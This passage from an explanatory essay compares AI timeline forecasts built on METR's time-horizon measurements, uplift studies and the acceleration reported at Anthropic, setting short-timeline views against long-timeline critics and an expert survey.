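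The one small experiment on the size of these gains is METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and spent eight hours making a training script run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a 1.8-fold speed-up and a large improvement between two models released in the same year. But the experiment was a pilot on one easily scored task, and it compared the two models only with each other. Fable 5 would make people ten times as fast as they are without AI only if Opus 4.6 already made them about five and a half times as fast.

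### Spending, catching up, or AI

Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs, while leaving open how much of it came from AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Both could be right, because companies also spend money on staff, data and computing power for experiments, and an increase in these could speed up progress even if training compute grew no faster than before.

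Naam also thinks that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with competitors. OpenAI's researchers also use agents heavily, but since August 2025 the company's internal index has risen only about 1.2 times as fast as Epoch AI's index has since late 2024. If AI had nearly doubled the pace of research everywhere, OpenAI's index should have risen faster. However, the two indices use different tests, and OpenAI's heaviest use of agents began only in the middle of 2026, so much of the effect may not have appeared yet.

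Whether the acceleration is likely to last depends on its cause. If it came mostly from spending or catching up, it should fade once budgets stop growing so fast or Anthropic has caught up. If it came mostly from AI, better models would speed up the research that produces the next ones, and doubling times could keep getting shorter. METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the following 12 months, but it isn't confident in that conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

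A 1.9-fold acceleration would shorten a four-month doubling time to 2.1 months. The horizon would then grow from 16 hours to one month in 7 months instead of 14. This assumes that horizons and Anthropic's index speed up together. METR's public measurements don't yet show doublings that fast.

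## How forecasters who expect long timelines read the same data

Some people accept METR's measurements and still expect to wait decades for transformative automation. One formula covers both their forecasts and the short ones:

months to go = doubling time × log₂(gap × required horizon / current horizon)

The required horizon is the length of task that agents must handle before the predicted event happens. The gap is how many times shorter agents' horizons are on real work than on METR's suite. Suppose the event requires a horizon of one working year (2,000 hours), and agents start from the roughly 16 hours that METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. With no gap, the horizon must grow 125-fold, or 7.0 doublings. A 40-fold gap, about the size of the one Naam calculated for Google, raises that to 12.3 doublings.

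The table counts from May 2026 and uses three doubling times. Kinniment and colleagues measured the shortest, and seven months is METR's original figure.

| Doubling time | No gap | 40-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 25 months (June 2028) | 44 months (January 2030) |
| 7 months | 49 months (June 2030) | 86 months (July 2033) |
| 12 months | 84 months (May 2033) | 147 months (August 2038) |

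If time horizons on real work are shorter than those on the task suite by a constant factor, the forecast date moves back by months or a few years. At the current pace, that factor would have to be about 10²² to delay the one-year horizon until 2050. With a 40-fold gap, a doubling time of just under two years would cause the same delay. A forecast of decades therefore depends on growth slowing, the gap widening, or some obstacle that horizons don't measure.

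### A fifty-fold gap

Steve Newman, who writes the newsletter Second Thoughts, estimated the size of the gap soon after METR's first paper. In *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post*, he starts from METR's forecast of a one-month horizon in about five years. He divides horizons by five to raise the success rate from 50% to 80%, and by ten because METR's staff had worked 5 to 18 times as fast as its contractors. Closing the resulting 50-fold gap takes 5.6 doublings, or 40 months at seven months per doubling.

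That makes a little over eight years. Newman then allows extra time for messier tasks and for work outside software, without calculating how much either would add. He concludes that AI with fully human abilities across a broad range of tasks is at least ten years away, which means 2035 or later.

Part of his argument is that AI may improve more slowly at some kinds of work than at others, just as manufactured goods get cheaper at different rates as production grows. Wind turbines, for example, have fallen in price more slowly than solar panels. He also thinks AI must get close to 100% success before it counts as human-level, because an employee who is stuck can ask a colleague, whereas AI systems are so alike that they tend to get stuck on the same problems.

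A commenter on the post replied that the tenfold allowance for context is far too large for long tasks, because a newcomer might take two months on a month-long task, or six in a difficult field, but not five to 18 months. If newcomers take twice as long, the gap shrinks from 50-fold to tenfold, and the delay from 40 months to 23. Newman agreed that the difference should shrink, but he still wanted to discount the short horizons of 2025.

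He also saw that this discount could make past growth look faster. If a newcomer needs 80 minutes to learn the code, a task that takes the newcomer two hours takes an insider 40 minutes, and one that takes the newcomer four hours takes an insider 2 hours 40 minutes. A doubling of METR's horizon from two hours to four would then be a quadrupling when measured in insider time.

The change in doubling time has since moved the forecast more than this dispute could. With Newman's 50-fold gap, a 16-hour starting point and doublings every 3.6 months, agents would reach a one-month horizon in early 2029. His original figures implied 2033. Even in 2025, he had planned to conclude that strong AGI (artificial general intelligence) almost certainly couldn't arrive within five years, but he held back after METR's measurements for o3 and o4-mini were above the trend. In the comments, he calculated that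 AGI would arrive in 2029 if horizons doubled every three and a half months and it took two more years to go from month-long coding tasks to AGI. He considered those assumptions fairly aggressive, and later noted that he had left out the move from 50% to 80% success.

Another commenter objected to Newman's claim that the study provides little evidence about AGI beyond counting against the most aggressive forecasts. The commenter argued that anyone who would have lengthened their timeline if METR had put the one-month horizon 20 years away should shorten it when the trend puts it five years away. How far to move depends on what one believed before. A third commenter thought that people who had given AGI by 2027 a 50% chance should lower it a little, while those who had given it 10% or less should probably raise it.

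### Reasons to expect slower growth

Marcus objects to the 50% threshold, which affects the level of the trend, and he also doubts that the trend will continue. He calls extrapolating it the "trillion pound baby fallacy". A baby may double its weight in its first four months, but it won't keep doubling every four months until college. AI companies might run short of chips or energy, and methods that suit code and mathematics, where a program can verify the answer, might not work elsewhere. He attributes much of the recent progress to tools such as code interpreters rather than to larger models. He gives no date for AGI.

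Marcus is right that the doubling must end at some point. But horizons have already doubled about 15 times since GPT-2, and they would reach one year after only 7 to 12 more doublings. He lists limits that could stop growth before then, but he doesn't estimate when any of them would.

In May 2026 he predicted that Mythos would complete under 20% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, and perhaps under 10%. A later Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, completed 15.8% in July, so he was probably right about Mythos. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. His point about how little paid work AI could do was sound, but it became much weaker within six months.

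On Toby Ord's constant-failure-rate curve, requiring 99% success instead of 50% delays a milestone by 22 months at the current pace of growth, and by longer if growth slows. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord argued that reinforcement learning produces little improvement for the computing power it uses, so keeping up the recent gains would be very expensive.

METR's November 2026 update shows no such slowdown yet, and a slowdown wouldn't necessarily mean that AGI is far off. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* also predicted a slowdown but still gave a median time to AGI of three years.

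Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, expects transformative AI to take much longer, and has put the automation of all remote work at around 2045. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he argues that AI still lacks many of the abilities a job requires, and he doubts that AI could rapidly improve itself through software alone. Such forecasts are based partly on AI research needing computing power for experiments as well as people to design them, so many automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results. Epoch AI named this as a crucial reason some researchers had longer timelines than the scenario *AI 2027*.

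With a 40-fold gap, agents would reach a one-year horizon as late as 2045 only if horizons doubled every 19 months from now on. Horizons would double about that slowly, every 20 months, if computing power grew only 1.5-fold a year. But companies can probably keep computing power growing rapidly until about 2030. If horizons double every 3.6 months, all 12.3 doublings needed are complete before the end of 2030. If they double every seven months, 7.9 are complete by then, and the remaining 4.4, at 20 months each, take until 2038. For Erdil's date of 2045 to hold, horizon growth would therefore have to slow well before spending growth does, or further obstacles would have to remain after agents reach a one-year horizon.

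METR's study at Anthropic is the best reply to the argument about experiments. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause of the acceleration there. METR thought that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it had lasted. If AI labour did cause most of it, a shortage of computing power for experiments had not yet cancelled out the benefits of that labour. The shortage could still become more severe as AI does more of the other work.

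### What a widening gap would do

Naam also gives no date in his comparison of benchmarks with company records. His case for a long wait depends on the gap continuing to widen. If horizons on the suite double every D months and the gap doubles every G months, horizons on real work double every

D × G / (G − D) months

If D is 3.6 months and the gap doubles every six months, real-work horizons double every nine months. If the gap doubles every 4.5 months instead, real-work horizons double every 18 months. If the gap grows as fast as the suite's horizons, real-work horizons don't grow.

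OpenAI's published success rates fit both slow and fast growth, so they are consistent with very different forecasts. If the 80% horizon was 16 minutes in October 2026 and doubles every 19 months, OpenAI's agents will reach a 2,000-hour horizon in early 2047. If it was 28 minutes and doubles every three and a half months, they will reach it in spring 2030.

The forecasters whom Naam criticises have graded their own scenario. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, and by July they had raised this estimate to about 75%. At that pace, the scenario would be late by months or a few years, not decades.

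But those measures include benchmark scores and company revenue. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by the same research group, the speed-up of AI companies' own software research lagged far behind the other measures. The group attributes part of the lag to having overestimated how much AI was helping at the scenario's starting point. The shortfall still supports Naam's view that forecasts based on benchmarks are least accurate about real work.

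### Obstacles outside the formula

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's economic effects will take decades even if its abilities improve quickly. They treat inventing a method, developing products that use it, and adopting those products as separate stages. Adoption depends on how fast organisations, laws and habits change. Factories, for example, needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings and working methods around them.

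In the formula, this adds years after agents reach the required horizon, and a shorter doubling time doesn't reduce that delay. The argument is strong for hospitals, courts and other places where mistakes can do serious harm and rules change slowly.

The argument from slow adoption is much weaker for the automation of AI research, because the company that builds an agent can start using it the same day. OpenAI's researchers have adopted agents very quickly, and anyone who counts a sharp speed-up in AI progress as transformative doesn't have to wait for the rest of the economy to do the same. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the rest of the economy would still adopt better models slowly, so faster research need not bring equally fast economic change. Here the two sides often disagree more about which event to forecast than about when it will happen.

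*Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* compares several outside views, which are forecasts based on general trends, and finds that only one seems to support short timelines. Even that one can point to "more like 2050", depending on how one asks the question. The METR chart moved the post's author towards shorter timelines, but almost everything else moved them towards longer ones. The world didn't look as though AGI were reshaping it, and the author didn't find chatbots especially useful.

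Sales figures are a partial reply. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, passed $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after its release. This revenue shows that programmers find agents useful, but it is tiny compared with the value of all intellectual work.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The individual forecasters above chose to write about time horizons, so they are an unusual group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey of a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events). The survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

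It asked when more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists, using a demanding definition. The system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. It must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. If it does, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. The experts' dates are often quoted without the condition that AGI arrives before 2100. Someone who held all of the experts' median views would put the overall chance of AGI at 20% by 2039 and at 50% only by the late 2050s.

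The panel also forecast METR's 80% horizon, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened:

| Group | Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | Year it reaches eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. It is four hours in the chart that Naam reproduces. So the horizon had passed the public's forecast and nearly reached the other two with more than seven months of the year left.

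The experts' answers also imply a steep slowdown. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year requires a doubling every seven months, which is METR's original rate. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours by 2030 requires 1.2 doublings in three to four years, so each doubling would take at least two and a half years. These are medians of answers to separate questions, so no single expert necessarily holds both views. Still, growth from 3 hours 6 minutes at the seven-month rate would reach eight hours in early 2027, about three years before the experts' median.

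The panel's benchmark forecast was too low, and the effect on its 2050 AGI forecast depends on why. If the panel was right about growth and misjudged only the level, METR's May reading came about seven months early, which hardly matters for a date 24 years away. If the panel expected growth to be half as fast as it is, and based its AGI date on that growth, the remaining 24 years become 12 and the median moves to 2038.

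Many experts probably didn't base their date on time horizons. The definition requires AI to succeed in every non-physical occupation, so the date depends on the last occupation in which it succeeds. An expert could be badly wrong about software and still be right about the slowest field. The cost limit and the need for the panel to agree could add delay.

Forecasters have also overestimated progress, as Epoch AI did on computer use in 2025. But nobody can test a forecast for 2050 yet, so errors on near-term questions are the best available evidence about the experts' judgment. The experts underestimated time horizons, which is a good reason to move their long-range date somewhat earlier, with more confidence for software than for all occupations.

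The panel has begun to raise its expectations. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters twice, nine months apart, to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is comparable to electricity and level 9 to agriculture. The average rose modestly, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The second round took place before METR published its study at Anthropic.

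### How AI Futures reaches much earlier dates

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, accepts many of the same cautions but forecasts far earlier dates. Its main milestone in early 2026 was the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, had thought this would require an 80% horizon of three years. The group says he lowered the requirement to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

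That cut removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the four-month doubling time he assumed. His median moved about a year and a half earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, so the faster doubling time and the new readings must account for much of the change. Eli Lifland, another of the group's forecasters, moved his median from early 2032 to mid-2030.

Kokotajlo's date also depends on growth speeding up. Going from 3 hours 6 minutes to 2,000 hours takes 9.3 doublings, and at a steady four months per doubling, that would take until June 2029. A critic can therefore accept his required horizon and his current doubling time and still expect the milestone a year later than he does.

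By August, the group gave time horizons less weight, for a reason that long-timeline forecasters share. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says it is unclear which horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The group preferred to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated uplift at 2 and expected the excess over 1 to double every five months until uplift reached 20. For the excess to grow from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which leads to May 2028.

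This method also has an uncertain starting point. Kokotajlo's lower bound came from a METR study that found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought its sample was biased downwards. Starting from 1.2 delays the automated coder by a year, to May 2029. A longer doubling time would delay it further, as it does in forecasts from time horizons. Brendan Halstead, a third forecaster in the group, was less certain than the group's model implied and gave the automated coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030.

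The group's latest forecasts are earlier still. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher some time in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers than a team of the world's best human ones. Lifland's own median had been about 2030. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

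Their main reason was METR's study at Anthropic, from which they infer that AI has made progress there 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. Their simpler extrapolations also give somewhat different dates: mid-2028 from the growth in self-reported productivity, and late 2027 from the share of automated research tasks at Anthropic.

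These forecasts now depend on one company's acceleration rather than on a required time horizon, so objections to METR's task suite do little to weaken them. METR could publish only part of its evidence for that acceleration. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that timelines should shorten but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks some forecasters ignored earlier signs that should already have changed their forecasts and are now overreacting to the study. He would still be surprised if, without a deliberate slowdown, nothing close to such a system existed by the end of 2028.
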